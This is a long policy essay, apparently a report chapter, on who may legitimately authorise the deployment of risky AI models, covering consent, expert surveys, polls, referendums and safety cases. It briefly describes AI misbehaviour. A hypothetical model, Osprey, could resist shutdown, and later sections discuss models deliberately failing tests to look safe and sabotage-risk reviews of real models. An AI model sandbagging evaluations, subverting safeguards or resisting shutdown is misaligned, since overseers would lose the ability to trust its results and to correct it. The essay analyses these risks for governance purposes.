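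Democratic authorisation replaces everyone's consent with a collective decision. Its weakness is that a majority can vote to endanger other people. Suppose Arden votes 60 to 40 to let Heron run one district's water supply, and that district voted against it. The vote is democratic, but the district has a reasonable complaint, so authorisation needs limits that protect minorities.

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, argues that people with vast amounts of money or power at stake shouldn't make such decisions alone. He also wouldn't rely on those who have worked hard to make a system safe, because they find it difficult to think critically about what could still go wrong. But the people with no stake often know the least about the system. Impartiality is a good criterion for choosing reviewers, but it can't give them authority,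 because a well-informed stranger with nothing to gain has no more right to endanger Arden than Northlake does.

Sharing the benefits of a risky deployment makes the risk fairer but doesn't authorise it, just as returning someone's car with a full tank doesn't mean they agreed to lend it. The benefits of a dangerous model can include protection from it. Companies with early access to Mythos could repair their software before attackers found the flaws, while everyone else had to wait. IHRB's *AI backlash is brewing* (2026) warns that releasing models only to selected companies also adds to fears about concentrated power.

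Whether a deployment can be reversed depends on how the model is released. Northlake can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall published weights. Switching a model off also doesn't undo the theft of a password, and a hospital that depends on Heron can't rebuild its records system overnight. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, adds that an identifiable human institution must hold the power to shut a system down, and must be able to use that power without being more capable than the system. Osprey, which could resist being shut down, would fail this test. A deployment can pass the test and still be illegitimate. The contractor who secretly connected an AI system to a town's water pumps could have unplugged it at any time, but he had no right to connect it.

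The last condition comes from a tradition in political philosophy that Rost draws on, which holds that people are unfree if someone can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. Every successful product gives its maker some power, so the condition can't forbid every gain in power. It could reasonably forbid deployments that would create so much power that courts, voters and competitors could no longer stop the developer.

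### A company that becomes a government

In *AGI and World Government* (2026), the research organisation Forethought argues that the first project to build AGI might cross that line. Somebody must decide whose instructions the system follows, and by default this would be the project's own board. If the system then improved itself very quickly, the project might be able to disarm other countries and stop anyone else from building a rival. Its board would then in effect govern the world, even if nobody had planned it.

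This depends on very fast progress that others can't match. If competitors catch up within months, the project is just a successful company. A private company is also less likely than a government to gain such a lead, because its own government could take it over first.

Forethought argues that a coalition of democratic governments should lead an AGI project, with voting shares fixed in advance so that no member could gain control by rapidly increasing its population. The arrangement should be temporary, as it was for the satellite organisation Intelsat, and members should be bound to renegotiate it after some years. Countries outside the coalition should get major benefits and credible assurances that the coalition will respect their sovereignty. Forethought holds these views weakly and doesn't claim they are right all things considered.

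The paper gives three reasons for not including every country. First, the United States probably wouldn't agree to give up so much power. Second, in a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition. Third, going from one ruler to 100 million voters multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while including all eight billion people multiplies it by only another 80.

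The multiplication is a good argument about the diversity of views in the project, but it doesn't help people in countries outside the coalition, who have no vote whether one person or 100 million people are in charge. The assurances are also hard to make credible. Once a project can disarm everyone, nobody can force it to keep a promise, so outsiders would need leverage over it before then, such as control of parts it needs to make chips.

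### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

AI companies are already deciding how much danger other people must accept. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) object that these companies and AI safety organisations have taken this decision away from the public. They contrast these groups with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped to found the study of nuclear risk. Starr thought that technologists in a democracy should only measure risk, and that it was a sign of autocracy when experts also decided how much risk to accept.

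Suppose Arden must choose between two projects. One will kill about one person a year. The other has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people at once. An engineer can establish that both have an expected toll of one death a year, but not which is worse, because that depends on how much more people mind a disaster than a series of separate accidents.

In a 2024 letter about SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed, Anthropic favoured letting companies decline to guard against catastrophic risks they didn't believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". Saunders, who quotes the letter, replies that others would be in peril too. He expects the first AI catastrophe to come from a company that miscalculated a risk or didn't believe in it, and the threat of a lawsuit won't deter a company that sees no danger.

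Companies do have one good excuse for choosing their own limit, since they have to use some number until a public body sets one. Starr himself recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Experts can propose a limit without taking over the decision, as long as somebody else has the power to reject it.

Khlaaf and West also think that AI companies use an arms race and "speculative" existential risks as pretexts for lowering safety standards. Readers who take those risks seriously can still accept their argument about who should decide, because the possibility that a deployment might kill everyone is an even stronger reason not to leave the decision to its developer.

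### Companies, states and outsiders

Some people think a company that obeys the law needs no further mandate. A column in the South African newspaper Daily Maverick describes the usual view that companies build products, customers decide whether to buy them, and governments occasionally ban something harmful. Companies release new phones without a referendum, and voters who dislike a product can elect people who will restrict it. If every release needed political approval, officials could favour their friends.

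This works for harms that fall mainly on the customer or that a court can remedy afterwards, but not when Heron causes a bystander's death. The absence of a law doesn't always reflect a public decision either. Saunders reports that Anthropic persuaded California's legislators to drop a proposed state office for frontier models from SB 1047. He thinks the office could have represented the public in high-risk decisions. Lobbying is legal, but a company that helps to remove a check can't then treat the lack of that check as permission.

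#### States must authorise

Just Security proposes letting a regulator test models before release and hold back any that cross a threshold lawmakers have set in advance. In 2026 the US government began to use a similar power without a law authorizing it or a threshold set in advance.

Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026) reports that in February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic to remove its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk. In the spring the White House stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, according to Zvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* (2026). The European Union wanted access for its own key firms, and Anthropic was willing to provide it. Zvi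 doubts that the White House had any legal power to block this access.

On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company switched both models off for everyone. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic said the government hadn't given it detailed written support for the decision. The department had lifted the controls by 1 July, still without an explanation, as Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*.

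The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to partners that the government approved "customer by customer". Gold found that companies were confused about which agency was in charge (*White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, 2026). Brad Carson, who runs a political group that favours AI safety, told her the government may recall dangerous models but called its approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

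In July CNBC reported that the Trump administration was now dictating who could use the newest models, in a story that ChinaTechNews republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. The official said cooperation was voluntary and companies still decided when and how widely to release their models, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*.

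An American trying to find out who was deciding would therefore have found a report that the government was deciding and a statement from an official that the companies were. This is the problem of the litter constables. An elected government has a better claim to decide than Anthropic does, but it loses much of that advantage if citizens can't tell whether it has decided anything. The Pentagon's demand also shows that governments have their own interests in what AI is allowed to do. The policy analyst Neil Chilson, whom Zvi cites, warns that informal vetoes can be worse than formal rules because they favour people with connections.

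#### People abroad must have a say

A flaw in a web browser endangers people in every country that uses it, and American voters can't authorise a risk on behalf of Kenyans. OpenAI once seemed to agree. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed that an international authority be able to restrict how widely companies deploy the most powerful systems, and that people around the world democratically decide the limits for AI. OpenAI paid for experiments in gathering public views, but according to *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, these were purely advisory and had no connection to the company's release decisions. Polls and citizens' assemblies can show what people want, but someone must also be required to follow the results.

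The main difficulty is that many governments don't represent their people. If a dictator gets a vote on Heron, his subjects still have no say. Giving every country a veto would also let any one of them block a release for reasons unrelated to safety. A more modest version would give other countries early warning, access to defences and a formal way to object. This is much less than the power to authorise a release, but more than the foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 got in June.

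### A reckless rival

Suppose Northlake has finished a successor to Heron. It puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% if it deploys now and 0.5% if it spends six more months on safety. Its rival, Calder, has a model with a 10% risk and an even chance of deploying it during those six months. If Calder goes first, Northlake will shelve its own model. The risk from waiting is then

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.5% = 5.25%

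Deploying now looks much safer, at 2%. But this assumes that Northlake's deployment stops Calder. If Calder is just as likely to deploy anyway, the total risk from going first is

2% + 98% × (0.5 × 10%) = 6.9%

and waiting is better. With these numbers, deploying now makes the world safer only if it cuts the chance of Calder's deployment by more than about a third.

It isn't obvious how going first would stop Calder. Putting another chatbot on sale might only make Calder hurry. A system that could shut down Calder's data centres would stop it, but would also give Northlake the sort of power that worries Forethought. A stronger argument for going first therefore makes it less plausible that Northlake is entitled to decide alone.

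| View | What Northlake may do |
|---|---|
| Lawful companies need no mandate | Deploy now if no law forbids it, whether or not it has done the sum. |
| States must authorise | Show Arden's government the evidence, and deploy only if it agrees. |
| People abroad must have a say | Get Arden's approval and other countries' too. No existing body can give the latter, so a strict version means waiting. |
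| Saunders's principles | Seek the broadest approval that the time allows, and try to end the race. |
| Lazar's three demands | Deploy without authority only in a real emergency, if nothing less objectionable would work. |

Arden's government has options that Northlake lacks. If Calder is in Arden, the government can order it to wait too, which removes the reason to hurry. If Calder is abroad, Arden can negotiate with its government. A developer that decides alone is likely to overlook these options or dismiss them too soon.

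Saunders's first principle is to seek authority that is as broad and legitimate as circumstances allow. It avoids the main weakness of the stricter views, which require approval from a world body that doesn't exist. Six months is enough time to brief Arden's legislators, independent reviewers and some foreign governments. Northlake might argue that it needs secrecy, as the leaders of the Manhattan Project did when they kept most of Congress uninformed. Saunders would accept that only if Northlake could point to a specific threat based on current intelligence. The weakness of his principle is that Northlake judges what the circumstances allow, and a company in a hurry will conclude that they allow very little outside consultation.

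Saunders's other principles make that harder. A developer in a race should write down in advance what would make it stop, keep checking how close its rival is, and seriously try to negotiate. He notes that at some point Hitler was clearly not close to building an atomic bomb, and that the Americans might have learned this sooner. Northlake should therefore find out whether the evidence supports Calder's even chance. Saunders also wants the benefits of a risky action to far exceed the harms, perhaps tenfold, in case the estimates are wrong. Even if deploying were certain to stop Calder, Northlake would be imposing a 2% risk to avoid one of 5.25%, a ratio of only about 2.6.

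### Can an emergency replace authority?

Lazar argues that a grave and urgent threat can sometimes justify using power without authority, but that such cases should be rare and the objections to that power remain. Similarly, if your neighbour's house is on fire while she is away, you may break down the door without her permission to put it out, but that doesn't entitle you to make other decisions about her house afterwards.

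Northlake's emergency differs from a fire because the company has seen it coming for years, helped to cause it by racing, and will face another when the next model is ready, perhaps within months. Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency powers tend to become normal and to expand. If every release is an emergency, Northlake is using emergency powers as its normal way of making decisions.

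Governments can misuse emergencies too. The Commerce Department may have had good reasons for its order in June, and an urgent threat can excuse giving them late, but the department should still give them, especially once the order has ended.

A legislature can avoid much of this by deciding beforehand who may act in an emergency, on what evidence and for how long. Saunders points out that people can debate hypothetical cases without exposing secrets. Arden could pass a law that lets its Office of Model Safety approve an urgent deployment if two independent reviewers confirm the threat. The approval would last 60 days, after which parliament must vote. Whoever used that power would have real authority because parliament had granted it.

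The 60-day limit works only if somebody can undo the deployment. It would suit a plan to give Heron to hospital security teams while they repair their software, but it would be useless for publishing Heron's weights or switching on Osprey, because a vote on day 61 couldn't reverse either one.

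## How could expert consensus and public consent be measured?

A parliament could also decide in advance how much agreement a dangerous deployment needs. The best-known proposal of this kind is the Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only if there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will keep it safe and under control, and "strong public buy-in". More than 800 prominent people had signed at the launch, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). By mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute counted 134,015 signatures.

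The Statement doesn't specify what would satisfy either condition. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who signed it, calls it a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). The policy analyst Dean Ball objects that he can't see how existing research could continue if superintelligence had to be proven safe first. Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, replies that a statement of principle can be useful before anyone has worked out a policy. He adds that it's impossible to prove a superintelligence safe, and that people can only reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

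Ball's objection matters more once somebody tries to turn the Statement into law. Scientists learn most about a system by studying it, which a ban on development would prevent. A workable law would probably require consensus in steps, each on whether the next, slightly stronger system is safe enough to build and test.

### What would the experts have to agree on?

A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers gives some idea of how much they disagree. In it, 1,321 of them estimated how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some estimates were very high.

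Whether this amounts to a consensus depends on the statement. About two-thirds of the researchers or more should agree that "AI will probably not cause such a catastrophe," because if over a third had answered 50% or higher, the mean would have been above 16.2%. But at most half could agree that "the chance of such a catastrophe is below 5%," because at least half answered 5% or more.

Both statements are also about AI in general, while Arden has to decide about Osprey. Arden's parliament could ask the experts to assess this statement instead: "If Northlake deploys Osprey under the safeguards in its published report, the chance that people permanently lose control of it within ten years is below 1 in 10,000."

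Experts find it easier to agree on procedures. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) reports on a survey sent to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, of whom 51 replied. 98% of respondents agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment and let outsiders audit their models. But even if nearly every expert agreed that Northlake should test Osprey, half of them could still doubt that Osprey had passed.

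### Who counts as an expert?

Survey results can depend as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a slightly changed version of the extinction question, the median answer before the event was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, which probably explains much of the gap. The change to the question and two years of AI progress between the surveys may also have contributed.

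Arden could consult experts through a survey, a standing panel or a formal assessment of Osprey. The table gives one possible design for each.

| | Survey of researchers | Standing panel | Formal assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as an expert | Anyone who published at a major AI conference in the past three years | 40 scientists whom governments and universities nominate | 20 specialists in AI, security and biology, with full access to Osprey |
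| What they do | Agree or disagree with the Osprey statement | Debate the same statement in writing, then vote | Estimate the chance of losing control, with reasons |
| How much agreement is enough | 80% of those who answer | 32 of the 40, who publish any dissent | 18 of the 20 estimates fall below 1 in 10,000 |
| Company employees | They answer, but their answers form a separate total | They give evidence but have no vote | They answer questions but make no estimates |

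A survey reaches the most people, but few of them will have examined Osprey, and people who are good at training models aren't necessarily good at predicting disasters.

A panel has time to look at the evidence. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, organise this work using lessons from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It does not require researchers to agree on everything and calls for their debates and doubts to be visible. The climate panel would be an awkward template because it usually takes more than five years to produce a full round of reports, and Northlake might finish several models in that time. Governments also approve the panel's summaries line by line, and some governments would have a stake in Osprey.

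A formal assessment suits a single system best. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a project at MIT, collected judgements from more than 270 experts, including staff at the British and Korean AI safety institutes and risk managers at large companies. They estimated the probability of harms of different severity. Combining such estimates requires a rule. Suppose nine assessors put Osprey's risk at 1 in 100,000 and a tenth puts it at 1 in 100. The median is well within a limit of 1 in 10,000, but the mean is about 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. Before anyone applies either rule, somebody should ask the tenth assessor what the others may have missed.

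#### Company employees

Employees of AI companies often know the most about a model and have the most to gain from its release. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 US adults that the Future of Life Institute published with the Statement, suggests that their views also differ from other people's. In it, 52% of people working in AI supported unrestricted development, the highest share of any group listed, though a general poll can't have included many of them.

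Suppose 1,000 researchers answer the Osprey question and 300 of them work for AI companies. If 98% of the employees and 73% of the others agree, overall agreement is 80.5%. Osprey passes the 80% threshold, even though the researchers outside AI companies fell short of it. Arden could require 80% agreement in each group, so that the survey still draws on the employees' knowledge but their answers can't make up for a shortfall among the others.

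If Arden could use only one of these methods, it should choose the formal assessment, because the assessors would have examined the system they were judging. A survey would still help check whether Arden had picked unusually optimistic assessors.

### What do polls show about public consent?

Several polls in 2026 asked Americans about the pace of AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers one by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) covers one for Politico. The table also includes Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Exact wording is in quotation marks.

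| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 US adults | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
| Quinnipiac, same poll | Same | What should US companies do about the pace of development? | Stop until someone can evaluate safety 30%, slow down 47%, keep the pace 14%, speed up 5% |
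| Politico, 13–15 September | 2,064 US adults, online | Should AI development pause or continue? | Pause 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% |
| Pew, 17–23 February | US adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 63%, right pace 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |

A Politico poll found 48% in favor of a pause, but only 30% chose to stop in a Quinnipiac poll that also offered slowing down. Politicians who wanted a mandate for a pause and those who opposed one would each quote the poll that suited them.

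The general direction of public opinion is much clearer. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compares five surveys from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos, each of 1,320 to 3,488 people. All five found more people negative than positive about AI. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle option. A Quinnipiac poll in March found a narrower gap, with 55% expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expecting the opposite.

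Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up for because their results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the same question, the figure was 3%.

By any of these measures, AI doesn't have strong public buy-in in the United States today. But poll respondents can favor goals that a government may have to choose between. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted AI development to slow down and also wanted the US to develop AI faster than China. Arden can't tell from either answer whether to deploy Osprey.

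#### The poll behind the Statement

The Future of Life Institute announced that 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. In Bryson Gillette's full results, that 64% includes the 30% of respondents who think nobody should ever develop superintelligence, so only about 34% chose something like the Statement's condition.

This affects what "strong public buy-in" could mean. If those 30% never change their minds, no amount of evidence can raise support above 70%, and a law requiring 75% support would be a permanent ban.

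The institute's president, Max Tegmark, also said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He apparently got this figure by subtracting the 5% who supported unregulated development from 100%, which counts everyone who was unsure as an opponent. By contrast, Bryson Gillette classed 16% as "bought in" to developing superhuman AI under current conditions.

Campaigners on any side can word poll questions to suit themselves. In February 2026, the institute asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between pairs of opposing statements, and more than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI (*New Poll*, 2026). But whoever writes both statements can make one of them hard to choose, so someone with no stake in the answer should write any official question.

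### From opinions to decisions

Someone also has to turn opinions into a decision, and Americans disagree about who that should be. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters (*Voters say go slow on AI development*), 28% said the tech industry should oversee AI, 26% said state governments, 24% said Congress and 11% said the president.

A vote by elected representatives is the most familiar method. Senator Sanders' draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quotes the Statement's two conditions but replaces them with requirements that are easier to verify. Its ban on new AI data centres would last until Congress passed laws on a list of subjects, including federal approval of AI products before release, and expressly ended the ban. However, a later Congress could repeal the ban without passing any of those laws. Many voters also might not feel that Congress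 had consented for them, since about four in ten told AP-NORC that they trust neither party on AI.

A referendum lets voters decide for themselves. In 1978 Austria asked its voters whether to switch on a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. About 50.5% voted no, a margin of roughly 30,000 votes, and the plant has never run. Voters can therefore stop a dangerous technology even after the money has been spent. But a few votes can decide the result, and a yes by the same margin would hardly be "strong" buy-in.

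Citizens' assemblies give a small group time to learn about a subject before voting on it. Ireland randomly selected 99 people for an assembly that spent five weekends on the country's abortion ban. In 2017, 64% of its members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason, and in a referendum the following year 66% of voters repealed the ban. The assembly worked well as preparation for the referendum, but it would have had a much weaker claim to decide alone, because nobody had elected its members.

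#### A public exercise on AI rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans which rules a chatbot should follow. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people can submit statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, and Anthropic trained a model on it.

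About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. In tests, a model trained on the public's version was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's, and it showed less social bias. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

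So the exercise had a real effect, but Anthropic decided how large it would be. Abiri's *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes removing that choice. The public would write a constitution through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations, and developers would have to use it to train every frontier model in the country. Even this would only settle how a model should behave, not whether it should be released, and the 2023 participants did not vote on release either.

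### A consent condition for Osprey

Arden's parliament could combine several of these methods in one condition.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | "May Northlake deploy Osprey under the safeguards in its published report?" |
| Body | Arden's registered voters decide by referendum. Before they vote, a citizens' assembly of 150 residents writes a booklet that goes to every voter. |
| Majority | Northlake may deploy Osprey if at least 60% of those voting say yes and at least half of registered voters take part. |
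| Date | The vote takes place on the first Sunday in October, at least 90 days after independent assessors accept the safeguards. |
| Repeat votes | If the vote fails, Northlake may ask again the following October. |

This is usable, but opponents could block a good deployment by staying at home. Suppose Arden has 10 million registered voters, of whom 4 million want to vote yes and 2 million no. If they all vote, turnout is 60%, the yes side gets 67%, and Osprey passes. If 1.1 million opponents stay at home, the yes side gets 82%, but turnout falls to 49% and the vote fails. Arden could fix this by replacing the turnout rule with a requirement that at least 35% of all registered voters vote yes, because staying at home would then achieve no more than voting no.

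Northlake could exploit the rule on repeat votes. Suppose Osprey is unpopular, but ordinary swings in opinion give it a 20% chance of passing in any one year. If the results are independent, the chance that it passes at least once in five years is

1 − 0.8^5 = 67%

A yes vote could be permanent because Osprey could resist being shut down, whereas a no vote lasts only a year. Arden could require two yes votes a year apart, which would make approval by chance much less likely. But if Osprey could cure diseases, people it could have saved would die during the extra year.

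Neither change helps people in other countries, whom Osprey would also endanger and who have no vote in Arden.

### Does using AI amount to consent?

Some people may doubt that public consent needs to be measured, since the public seems to have accepted AI by using it. This argument is partly right. People who use Heron every day evidently find it useful, whatever they tell a pollster, and they have accepted some risk that it will make mistakes in their own work.

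Many people use AI and still want it to slow down. Pew Research Center found that in 2026 about one in four Americans used chatbots daily, while a majority thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a similar pattern across countries from Gallup, which found that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more afraid of the future. Frequent users seem friendlier to the industry, but only 39% of daily users in Bryson Gillette's poll supported unrestricted development.

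Consent also requires being able to refuse. If a nurse stops using Heron, Northlake will still build Osprey, and she will be in just as much danger. Her hospital may not even let her stop using it. People who have never used AI would face the same danger. Using Heron to write emails doesn't show consent to Osprey, just as flying every week doesn't show support for weaker aviation rules.

### Can consent stay informed when AI can persuade?

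AI systems may also influence the vote. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that about 21% of Americans told AP-NORC they used or planned to use AI for information about a candidate or ballot issue. If the same share of Arden's voters asked Heron about Osprey, 2.1 million people would get information from a product of the company that wants them to vote yes.

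*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI models could change the political views of nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A model could therefore persuade enough voters to decide a referendum while leaving them less informed than before.

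Northlake might prefer voters who know little about AI. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 79% of the people who knew most about current AI called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who knew least. The two groups also differed in age and education, so knowledge may not explain the whole gap.

Persuasion is normal in any campaign, and voters can cope with it if they know who is trying to persuade them and can hear the other side. Arden could require chatbots to give voters the assembly's booklet whenever they ask about the referendum. Independent testers could ask Heron thousands of questions about Osprey and publish any bias they found. The assembly could also meet without AI assistants.

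These precautions might work for Heron, but they probably wouldn't for Osprey, which would be better at persuasion than any human campaigner. A vote held after Osprey had begun talking to the public might mainly measure how persuasive it was. Arden should therefore hold the vote while only testers have access to Osprey. Voting before Northlake trains Osprey would be even safer, but the assessors would have no system to examine.

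## How could outsiders check whether a condition has been met?

Arden can't hold its referendum on Osprey until independent assessors have accepted the safeguards. The assessors will need evidence, but Northlake holds most of it, knows far more than they do, and wants their approval. The evidence they should ask for depends on the trigger.

| Evidence | Trigger it can check | Access the assessors need | What it can miss |
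|---|---|---|---|
| Computing records and chip counts | Training compute | Usage logs, purchase records, entry to data centres | What the computation was for |
| Capability tests | Capability | The model, including a version that doesn't refuse | Abilities that testers fail to bring out |
| Safety case | Estimated risk | The developer's argument and the data behind it | Dangers nobody has thought of |
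| Audit | Setting of use | Documents, staff and working systems | Whether the promised safeguards are good enough |
| Embedded evaluators | Setting of use, especially inside the company | Continuing access like an employee's | Whatever the company withholds |
| Incident reports | Red lines on behaviour | A duty to report, and logs to check the report against | Incidents nobody noticed |
| Whistleblowers | Any trigger, if someone is hiding the facts | Legal protection and somebody to tell | Facts that no employee knows or dares to report |

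A compute threshold is the easiest to check, because much of the work is arithmetic. Suppose Northlake's data centre has 100,000 chips, each of which does 10^15 useful operations a second. Training Heron there would take

2 × 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15) = 2 million seconds

or about 23 days. If power records show that the centre ran for only ten days, Northlake can't have trained Heron in it. Proving that a training run did happen is harder, since the same chips could have spent those 23 days answering customers' questions.

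An audit can confirm that only vetted laboratories have access to Heron, as Northlake promised. But a company can pass such an audit even if its promise does little to reduce the risk.

Incident reports arrive after the event, and the company usually decides whether there is anything to report. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI investigates an event and then determines whether it must tell the authorities. An employee who disagrees can report outside the company, and the European Commission has launched a confidential tool for such reports, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. Anthropic lets its staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously and promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly.

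### How much does a passed test prove?

Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous. A test misses 20% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. This is what happens to 1,000 models:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Safe | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

Of the 875 models that pass, 20 are dangerous, or about 2.3%. The test has cut the risk by more than three quarters, so it is worth doing. But if "dangerous" means able to cause a catastrophe, 2.3% is still far too high for most people. The test also leads to disputes, because 45 of the 125 models that fail are safe, and every developer whose model fails will say it is one of the 45.

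The result also depends on the assumption that 10% of new models are dangerous, and nobody knows the true share. If half were dangerous, about 17% of the models that passed the same test would be dangerous. A test that was good enough for one generation of models may therefore not be good enough for the next, even if it is just as accurate.

These figures assume that a dangerous model does its best. A model that can tell it is being tested might do badly on purpose and so look safe. If half of the 80 dangerous models that now fail did this, 60 would pass, and the dangerous share of passing models would rise to 6.6%. If all 80 did it, 100 dangerous models would pass along with the 855 safe ones, and the share would be 10.5%. That is slightly higher than the 10% the testers started with, so passing would give no reassurance.

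Testing twice would help only if the two tests had different weaknesses. A second test that made its mistakes independently would reduce the original 2.3% to about 0.5%. If the same 20 models got past both tests, the figure would still be about 2.4%. Assessors therefore need other kinds of evidence, such as how the developer trained the model and what the model has done in everyday use. They can't get that evidence by testing the model through the public version of a product. OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a minimum, since better tools or prompts may bring out more.

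### A safety case for Heron

In a safety case, the developer has to connect its evidence to a definite conclusion, which gives outsiders something specific to challenge. Suppose Northlake wants to sell access to Heron, and Arden's limit for added biological attacks is 1 in 10,000 a year. Northlake might argue as follows, using the same invented figures as before.

| Step | What it contains |
|---|---|
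| Claim | For the next six months, selling access to Heron will keep the added risk of a biological attack within 1 in 10,000 a year. |
| Argument | At most 20 capable attackers a year will try to use Heron. At most one in 2,000 will get past its safeguards. Its help will raise an attacker's chance of success by at most one percentage point. Multiplied together, these give 0.0001 attacks a year. |
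| Evidence | A government estimate supports the 20 attackers, and a laboratory trial supports the one percentage point. Hired attackers made 6,000 attempts to get past the safeguards, and all of them failed. |
| Challenge | Outside assessors look for ways in which the claim could be false even if all the evidence is genuine. |

Northlake chose 6,000 attempts because, if they are independent and all fail, we can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below one in 2,000. For *n* attempts, the limit is 3/*n*.

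The assessors should ask whether the attempts were independent. If 30 people each tried 200 small variations of one idea, Northlake has something closer to 30 independent attempts than 6,000, and the limit it can defend is 3 ÷ 30, or one in ten. The expected number of attacks then rises to 0.02 a year, 200 times Arden's limit. The assessors might also point out that a real attacker can keep trying for longer than a hired one.

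Northlake could answer by hiring a more varied group of attackers, or by narrowing the claim to vetted laboratories. If it can do neither, the case fails and Heron stays off the market. A successful case should also list what would invalidate it, such as someone publishing a way around the safeguards. OpenAI's framework already requires the company to record foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold.

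In 2025, Anthropic had evaluators at METR review its argument that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave them both redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith, and it warned that its methods wouldn't work against a developer that tried to game the review.

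Apollo Research, another evaluator, is examining a similar argument at OpenAI. It will test whether OpenAI's training gave models a reason to subvert the company's safeguards, whether demanding tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it. These claims support one another less than they seem to, because a clean record from internal use would be much weaker evidence if OpenAI couldn't detect the reasoning.

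### The White House Accord

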